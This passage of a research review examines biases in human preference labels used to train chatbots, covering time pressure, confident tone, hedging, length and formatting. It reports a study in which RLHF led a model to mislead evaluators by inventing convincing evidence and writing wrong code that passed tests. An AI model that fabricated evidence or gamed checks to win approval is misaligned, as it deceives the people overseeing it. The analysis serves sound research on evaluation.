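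Counting two similar terriers as one breed, accuracy was 88% in the group with the shortest view, 98% with one second and 96% with two and a half seconds. The drop at the longest view might reflect boredom, because workers had to wait for the picture to disappear before they could answer, but with ten people per group it could also be chance. Even in the group with two and a half seconds, four people found the pace too slow and three found it too quick, so no single limit would have suited everyone.

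The shortest time limit reduced accuracy most on photographs that needed a closer look. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy fell from 95% at one second to 69% at a tenth of a second. A deadline for preference labels could similarly leave labels on easy pairs unchanged but make them less accurate on pairs where the better answer takes some work to recognize. In Xing's terms, the deadline would lower attention unevenly, which can reverse a ranking.

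Majority voting removed most of the errors from the dog labels. When the researchers sampled three workers from the fastest group and kept only the labels that at least two of them shared, more than 99% of the kept labels were correct, but they covered 161 of the 250 photographs, compared with 212 in the one-second group. Voting is unlikely to work as well for preferences, because two people guessing between two answers will choose the same one half the time, while two people guessing among ten breeds will rarely make the same mistake. Hurried annotators may also rely on the same surface cue, such as length, and majority voting won't remove the errors this causes.

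Time pressure may also affect reading differently from recognizing a dog. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. If this holds for annotators, shortening a generous time limit could leave their labels no worse, or even improve them, until they no longer have time to read both answers.

### Speeding up without a deadline

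Annotators also get faster when nobody rushes them. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes patterns in the crowd labels that Microsoft used to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Most of the analysis concerns ratings of how good a web page was for a given search, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. These raters were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour, so they gained little by hurrying.

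They still sped up by about 0.16 seconds with each label in a session. Their ratings also rose by about one point an hour and varied less from one page to the next, so practice may not fully explain the speedup. Thomas and colleagues conclude that tired raters increasingly satisficed, assuming that a page was good enough instead of checking, even though they had no financial reward for doing so.

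The time of day mattered more. Average ratings were up to 3.8 points below the overall average between two and six in the morning, and up to 2.7 points above it in the late morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between raters, so stricter people working at night don't fully explain it. New versions of a search engine typically differ by a few points at most, so rating one version at night and the other at noon could decide which scores higher.

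Moods should distort preference labels less than fatigue does, because a mood shifts the ratings of both answers. A tired annotator who has to pick one of two answers can't call both good enough, and may pick whichever is easier to choose.

Bing's staff also collected preference labels, but for pages of search results instead of chatbot answers. In one test, 1,000 untrained people compared two pages that were identical except that one had a bright green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% chose it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. If nobody truly preferred the green page, about half of these people must have been clicking at random, choosing the left page more often. Among experienced raters, the advantage of being on the left was only about 2%, which PreferRead could easily have missed.

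Annotators who speed up don't always disagree more as a result. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth of seven batches. Agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. The students also worked no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

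Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row, which the researchers took as a sign that they were labelling without paying attention. If so, their inattention showed in the sequence of labels but not in the time they spent on each one.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time share a similar context and energy level, but that seems a weak explanation for almost perfect agreement between people working separately. Labelling that many tweets almost simultaneously would be hard without starting together and keeping pace, so the students may have been sitting in the same room and talking. If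 they were, the high agreement in the early batches would partly reflect shared decisions, and the later fall in agreement would be larger than any loss of care alone would cause.

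## Confident answers and missed errors

An annotator can read an entire answer and still miss a wrong date or dosage because she would have to look it up to notice the error, but she can notice the answer's tone just by reading. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether annotators rely on tone instead of checking, and knew of no earlier work on this question with language models.

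### What lowers an overall score

The first experiment used 900 answers to how-to questions, product descriptions and summaries of news articles. Four language models wrote some of these texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of Prolific workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by how happy they would be with it as a user. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a refusal, repetition, a factual error or a misstatement of something in the prompt. Workers saw two texts at a time but scored each separately, so the scores resemble preference labels even though workers didn't choose between the texts.

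The researchers then used a Lasso regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. The regression gave no weight to four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar. This is weak evidence that they don't affect the score, because each occurred in under 1% of the texts. Lasso shrinks every estimate towards zero, and shrinks those for rare errors most. In its standard form, an error found in 1% of texts has to lower the score by about one point before it gets any weight.

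This shrinkage can't explain the gap between refusals and factual errors. Workers marked refusals in about 2% of the texts and factual errors in 6%, so the method shrank the estimate for refusals more, yet that estimate was still the highest. A better objection is that the regression counts only the factual errors that other crowd workers marked. If those workers missed some real errors, the weight for factual errors would look slightly too small, and if they marked correct statements as errors, it would look smaller still.

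A low weight may mean that raters didn't notice the errors or that they didn't mind them. Indifference seems unlikely to be the explanation in general. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM data and found that participants rated the importance of factual answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, almost level with helpfulness at the top of the list. But when the same people rated actual answers, their ratings were at least as closely related to features the survey hadn't mentioned, including refusal language, as to the researchers' text measures of what people said they wanted.

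The workers were not clicking at random either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two texts with the same model's answer to a different prompt, and workers rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. A random choice would fail this check half the time, so if all the failures came from random choices, at most about 6% of choices were random. But passing the check is no evidence that a worker checked any facts, because a glance is enough to see that a recipe does not answer a question about tyres.

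The instructions told the error-markers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both texts and a prompt, which could be a whole news article, and look for every kind of error in both texts.

### Off-topic answers seem less true

Workers also marked misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. An accurate paragraph about changing a tyre is still accurate under a question about gin. Workers marked misplaced answers as self-contradictory more often too, but did not mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting.

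Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a first impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements, which psychologists call a halo effect. The pattern fits, since anyone can see a refusal or a repeated phrase, while factual accuracy takes work to check, so a first impression can influence that judgement more. Some workers may instead have ignored the instruction and used "factually incorrect" to mean that the answer was wrong for the question. That would explain the marks for factual errors but not those for self-contradiction.

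If impressions spread in this way, asking annotators to rate accuracy separately will not fully isolate it, though it does seem to change what they attend to. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these followed the error marks more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Part of that difference must come from the same person giving both judgements, since someone who wrongly thinks she has found an error will also lower her score for it.

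### The same requests in another tone

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. They told the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use technical language. Including answers written without a style instruction, the five models produced 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of workers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

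Changing an answer's style can also change how many errors it contains. The researchers therefore annotated 300 examples themselves for each kind of error and used these annotations as the reference. The table gives the share of answers with each error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misstates the prompt: crowd | Misstates the prompt: researchers |
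|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Among cautious answers, the crowd marked factual errors in 7.1% and the researchers in 12.5%. Even if every crowd mark was right, the crowd found only 57% of the errors. Among assertive answers, the crowd marked errors in 2.2% and the researchers in 24.6%, so the crowd found at most 9%. Complexity made little difference to the share of factual errors the crowd found, which was at most 20% in simple answers and 24% in complex ones. But complexity did make repetition harder for the crowd to spot. The crowd marked it in 3.2% of complex answers and the researchers in 15.2%.

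These figures make a single annotator look worse than she is, because the crowd's mark was the majority verdict of four workers. If each worker independently spots an error with probability p, and a two-two split counts as half, then

probability that the majority marks the error = 3p² − 2p³

To match the table, p would have to be about 0.55 for cautious answers and 0.18 for assertive ones. On these assumptions, an annotator working alone would still catch errors in assertive answers only a third as often as in cautious ones.

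### How much the experiment can bear

The researchers acted as their own experts. They knew what they were testing and could hardly avoid noticing an answer's tone, so they may have searched the assertive answers harder for errors. Their sample was also small once divided by style. The percentages correspond to 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

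The main finding still holds. If the true error rate was the same in both styles, at the pooled figure of 19%, the crowd would have caught at most 37% of the errors in cautious answers and 12% in assertive ones. Workers also marked more factual errors in cautious answers, even though those answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. These marks do not depend on the researchers.

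The evidence that assertiveness raises overall scores is weaker. Across the answers, quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or better answers seem more assertive. The second explanation is made more likely by the question workers answered to rate assertiveness, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", because a well-supported answer is persuasive whatever its tone.

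The researchers used hidden instructions to make answers assertive or cautious regardless of their quality, so the experiment should show whether assertiveness raises scores. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than those with no style instruction. But the cautious instruction changed more than tone. It raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the error comparison, although they report that including them would not have changed the conclusions much. Some of the remaining cautious answers were also less useful. When one model had to be cautious about making sloe gin, it said it knew little about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin, which gave annotators a reason to score it low whatever its tone.

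### What hedging does on its own

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how sure the answer sounded and how long its explanation was. The shortest versions differed only in whether they began "I am sure that the answer is A" or "I am not sure that the answer is A". Participants rated the unsure versions much less likely to be correct. This held for GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, on both multiple-choice and trivia questions.

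Without a hedge to guide them, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer with the models' ordinary explanations, they would have rated the right one as more probable about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75 to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, so sensitivity to hedging is useful when hedges are informative.

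*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reported a similar result from an experiment with 210 people, who read exchanges about placing puzzle pieces and decided whether to accept the latest move. They accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves after a generic message, 57.1% after a more descriptive one and 36.4% after a hedged one. Hedging lowered their opinion of the moves in general, but it helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. The benefit depended on which messages were hedged. When messages were hedged based on a measure of the model's own uncertainty, participants did not get noticeably better at telling the moves apart.

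An answer can benefit from seeming confident without expressing certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. When an answer began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that expressed uncertainty was penalized across whole preference datasets. So an annotator comparing two answers already treats an ordinary unhedged answer as the confident one.

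### Expertise, time and tools

Hosking and colleagues hoped that trained and better-motivated annotators would miss fewer errors. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) gives some support for this. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of answers to 40 general questions, some with planted mistakes. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice that combined flute-playing with yoga. Crowd workers and 20 people with master's degrees then compared the versions in pairs.

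The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where the gap between two ratings implies a probability of winning. The crowd rated correct answers at 1091 and answers with several major factual errors at 1025, which implies that the correct answer would win about 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The graduates' ratings, 1162 and 892, imply 83%. The crowd also rated the answers with major errors slightly above accurate answers with faulty grammar, while the graduates rated them far below. The graduates made only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are rough. They were also not specialists in the subjects, which suggests that they were more careful or more skeptical than the crowd, rather than better informed.

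In a harder test, experienced evaluators who were paid for accuracy still missed many errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. They had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The study compared the model's answers before and after RLHF, which used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

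The evaluators used the full three minutes in both cases, but that was too little time to read passages of well over 3,000 words, so they had to rely mostly on the model's argument. After RLHF, the model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

Programmers fared better but showed the same trend. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the model's training and 47.9% of those written after it, although they spent slightly longer on the later ones. The training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgement. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Tone had little to do with these errors, which the students missed because they lay outside what they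 usually checked.

Ordinary crowd workers can check facts reasonably well when that is their whole task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked Prolific workers to research single sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot and judge whether they were accurate. The workers were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, which the researchers attribute to practice. But the workers also slowed from about 25 sentences an hour in the early round to an average of 13 across the later experiments, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

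Tools helped annotators only under narrow conditions. Jain and colleagues gave some workers help from an AI fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. Showing workers its search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its verdict and reasoning gave them another confident text to judge. This raised accuracy when the verdict was right and lowered it when the verdict was wrong, with no clear gain overall. By the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced accuracy.

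Results from Wen et al. and Jain et al. show that people catch more errors when they have the time and means to check. Neither group varied an answer's tone while holding its content fixed, so their results don't show whether a confident tone still misleads people who do check.

### A sincere judgement from a poor cue

Annotators who can't check the facts will do better than chance by choosing an unhedged answer over a hedged one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when language models hedged without being asked to, 64.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged answers. When a hedged answer is paired with an unhedged one and only one is right, it is the unhedged one about 73% of the time, assuming errors occur independently. The advantage is probably smaller when both answers address the same question, because models hedge more on hard questions and also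 get more of them wrong. Annotators who rely on hedging will also miss most errors, since 75.3% of the wrong answers were unhedged.

Hosking and colleagues did not ask workers to teach the chatbot, the workers had no stake in the scores, and their marks leaned too consistently one way to be noise. The simplest account is that the workers sincerely reported their judgement, which they based partly on how confident the answer sounded.

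Some people prefer confident answers even when they know them to be false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed Mechanical Turk workers two ChatGPT answers about a recent event and told them that one gave false information while the other admitted that it might not know. The paper reports that workers chose the false answer 69.6% of the time, but this figure is doubtful because the breakdown by gender assigns the same 247 choices to the honest answer. In a repeat, workers also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true. They chose the false answer 68.25% of the time, and the gender breakdown for the repeat also favors the false answer.

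In the repeat, 85% of the workers who chose the false answer judged the sentence correctly, so most of them were not deceived. They may have preferred a complete answer or thought the question was about style. Their labels are still reports, but of a taste rather than a mistaken belief, so better fact-checking would not change them. A developer would have to tell annotators to rank an admission of ignorance above a false answer.

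Reward models that learn from such labels show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on questions with known answers and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. Training a chatbot to score highly on such a reward model encourages it to stop hedging, whether or not it is right. The more it does so, the less annotators can learn from its tone when they next compare answers.

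## Longer answers, formatting and other features that win votes

Annotators can see how long an answer is and whether it has headings and lists before reading it. These features are also easy to count, so researchers have studied them more than any others.

### Length in the early studies

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won slightly more often in each of three preference datasets. Only one, WebGPT, consisted of people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Of the other two, one used upvotes from technical forums and the other used automatically generated labels.

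The labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training data by length, the model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Most of what the model had learned from these labels was therefore correlated with length.

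Singhal and colleagues then trained a chatbot on the WebGPT reward model. Its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the rise in its reward came from higher scores among answers of similar length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. Language models simulating annotators chose the resulting chatbot over the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the real reward model. These simulated annotators may themselves be biased toward longer answers.

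A year later, the team behind Chatbot Arena measured the same tendency in visitors' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the style of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = strength of model A − strength of model B + γ × style difference

For length, the style difference was the gap in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. The coefficient γ was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headings and bold text. In an otherwise even match, an answer one standard deviation higher in length would win about 56% of the votes, and an answer one standard deviation higher in lists would win about 51%.

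Adjusting for style changed the ranking of chatbots. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *RSI Arena* found the same preference for long and formatted answers in its own votes.

### Why longer answers might deserve to win

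None of this proves that annotators are biased towards length. A longer answer often contains more information, and someone who wants a complete answer will prefer it for that reason. LMSYS gave the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer and more likely to be right. Better models may also write longer answers, in which case length would predict votes even if annotators didn't care about it.

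Comparing answers from the same model can test the last explanation. In their reanalysis of the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly related to ratings than any other feature they measured. When different models answered the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, after adjustment for the model and other features. In later turns, where participants rated two answers from one model, the difference was 1.84 points. Differences between models therefore can't explain the whole preference for length, although the longer of two answers from one model may still contain more information.

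Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. The longer answers may have been more informative, but the survey asked about both qualities in a single item, so we can't tell from the ratings whether participants also took length as a sign of accuracy.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer but no better on the criteria most important for safety. Wu and Aji planted mistakes in answers and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short.

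The preference for length also seems to have limits. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that people slightly favoured the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length, but weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. All answers were under 300 words, and the researchers suspected that some of the longest contained gibberish.

### Reversing the lengths

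To separate length from quality, researchers have to change one without changing the other. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *JudgmentBench* with practising lawyers, who should be better judges of legal work than crowd workers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a clause or analysing a court order, at three levels of quality. They set the level with a hidden instruction to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, then made 1,530 comparisons between answers of different levels.

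The lawyers chose the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That answer was almost always the longer one, so always picking the longer answer would have matched it 99.3% of the time. The lawyers didn't simply pick by length, since they chose the shorter answer in about a third of the comparisons. But when they chose the longer answer, we can't tell from these figures whether they recognized its quality or were drawn to its length.

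The lawyers also worked quickly. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while in half of the pairs one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Reading 600 words takes two and a half minutes at an ordinary 240 words a minute. The lawyers saw each answer in two comparisons, so they didn't have to read everything afresh each time, but they probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may be quick partly because people use shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

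In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. The excellent answer stayed the same, and the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had to have about 2,000.

| Excellent answer compared with | Pairs | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, lengths reversed |
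|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. Inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain it, because lawyers who judged the unchanged pairs again would have switched some choices in each direction, and the overall rate should have stayed near 70%.

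Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original preference went along with length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else,

original rate = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

reversed rate = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57% of the time. Length accounts for 66% of their original advantage over guessing, with a wide interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

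The researchers caution that L doesn't measure bias. A model that has to write twice as many words may add useful analysis, in which case a lawyer who switches to the new version is responding to better content. If rewriting instead made the answers padded or repetitive, quality should have counted more heavily against them, and the true effect of length would be larger than 13.3 points.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers did not clearly prefer the longer answer more strongly when it had more extra content. They chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. One might expect a clearer increase if they valued the extra content, so the result fits a simple preference for whichever answer is longer. It would also fit if extra material adds less and less value as an answer grows.

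### Bold text, headings and lists

The effect of any one formatting feature on votes is even harder to isolate, because an answer with headings usually also has lists and bold text. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. They estimated how much each feature raised an answer's odds of winning, first alone and then together with others, accounting throughout for which models wrote the answers.

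| One standard deviation more of | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These are changes in odds, so even the 27% for bold text would only raise its share of votes in an even match from 50% to 56%. When all the features are estimated together, that share would be under 53%. The estimate for lists nearly disappears, but lists may still have an effect, because too few answers have lists without the other features to tell.

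In the full analysis, extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, less than bold text did, whereas LMSYS had found length far more important than any formatting. The two analyses measured length differently. Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference in tokens, and the typical answer on their site had almost 700 tokens. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers, compared with 6.3% among longer ones, so an additional paragraph may help a short answer far more than a long one.

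The link between bold text and votes depends on the task. Answers with bold text had 38.9% higher odds of winning on requests for advice. On translations, where emphasis has no obvious use, their odds were lower, though that estimate is uncertain. Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. Without adjusting for length and language, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds when people voted after one message and 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, but users choose whether to continue, so those who voted later may be different people with different questions.

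Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting a chatbot ranking for people's liking for format and length did not make it agree better with tests of ability, as would be expected if that liking were only a bias. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw votes, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after adjustment for all the measured features. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, though all of these changes could be due to chance. Better models may present their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some information about quality.

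Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can settle the matter. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had already run one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features of answers, which were length, use of lists, technical terms, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger, then rewrote each answer again to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers took the majority choice.

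People mostly didn't prefer answers with the added features. Across the five features, the average correlation between a stronger feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Lists were the exception. The models in the study preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of these pairs, so the majority must have chosen the list in at least roughly three-quarters of them. In a sample of ordinary training data, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure.

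This is good evidence that layout itself wins choices, since the content was nearly the same. It is weaker evidence that ordinary annotators resist padding. Most participants had passed a qualification for AI work and had to justify their choices in detail, so they probably read more carefully than usual. The researchers also told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made them care more about the lists. The rewrites also added more than padding. In the researchers' example, a long answer about exercise adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might want to know.

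### Letting a program find the features

These studies tested features the researchers had picked in advance, so they could not find preferences nobody suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features automatically and applied it to seven datasets. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might decide those choices.

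The method first converts each answer into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical summary of how the two differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

To make this summary readable, Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. They allowed 32 features for each dataset and made the network use only about four for a typical pair. With so few features, each one tends to stand for a single recognizable contrast. Suppose the first answer gives advice in a bulleted list and the second asks the user a question in a plain sentence. The feature for lists might then be +2 and the feature for asking questions −1, with nearly all the others at zero.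 A value is positive when the first answer has more of the feature and negative when the second does. The network's training data doesn't include which answer people chose.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with high values on a feature and writes a short description of how the answers differ, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer the description fits better. The researchers kept a description only if these marks clearly matched the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed.

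Only then do the labels come in. For each feature, the researchers fitted

log-odds of choosing A = constant + β × feature + γ × (words in A − words in B)

The γ term controls for length, so β measures whether people favour the feature itself, apart from the length that usually comes with it. The researchers used β to calculate how much the feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning.

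### How predictable the choices are

Movva and colleagues also used all the features together to predict people's choices, and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same data. They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair where people preferred it than in one where they preferred the second answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

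| Dataset | Source of the choices | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena's later name) | Visitors to the site | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | Paid participants | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators comparing four answers from one model | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | Upvotes on people's comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
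| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowd workers | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. On LMArena, 32 short descriptions did almost as well as a three-billion-parameter model, but they did much worse on HH-RLHF, which combines Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The features describe only the answers, but whether it is good to deflect a request depends on what the user asked. Adding information about how prompts and answers go together raised a simple model's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

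These results show that the labels are not pure noise, since pure noise could not be predicted from the answers at all. But many of the labels could still be random. Suppose that people toss a coin on two-thirds of the pairs and all agree on the rest. A model that predicted every agreed label correctly and gave even odds on the other pairs would reach an AUC of 1 − (2/3)²/2 = 0.78, slightly above the reward models' average of 0.766.

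Like agreement, predictability doesn't show what people were trying to do, and a feature can predict choices without causing them. For example, people might prefer answers with headings because those answers are also better organized. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a reward model will learn the feature either way.

### What wins in different datasets

In every dataset, people preferred structured formatting and direct answers that stayed on topic. Most other preferences varied by dataset. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning for some of the features, with length held constant.

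| Dataset | An answer that | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
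| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps over changes of mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The researchers had a language model mark which answer showed more of a given feature in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, so that they could compare the feature's effect across datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the strongest negative effect of all the features compared in PRISM.

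These conflicts don't necessarily mean that the annotators have different values. HH-RLHF includes judgements of harmfulness, so answers that comply with illegal requests unsurprisingly lose there. A visitor to LMArena who asks for a sexual story wants to read one and has no instruction to consider anything else. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had typically refused an unsafe request and the other had complied. Reddit's users were choosing among other people's comments on a forum where jokes are part of the entertainment.

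Labels like these can greatly affect a reward model. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 LMArena labels that most strongly penalized refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its other abilities didn't noticeably worsen. A developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF would be training on opposite preferences about refusals.

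The preferences people can express also depend on the answers they choose from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, so its labels record preferences about those features. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values. The answers were similar in style but recommended different things, and the labels mostly show which recommendations people liked.

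The strong dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment shows how such a label can mislead. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the researchers' examples, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. The annotators probably rejected that answer because it missed the point of the request. But a reward model could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

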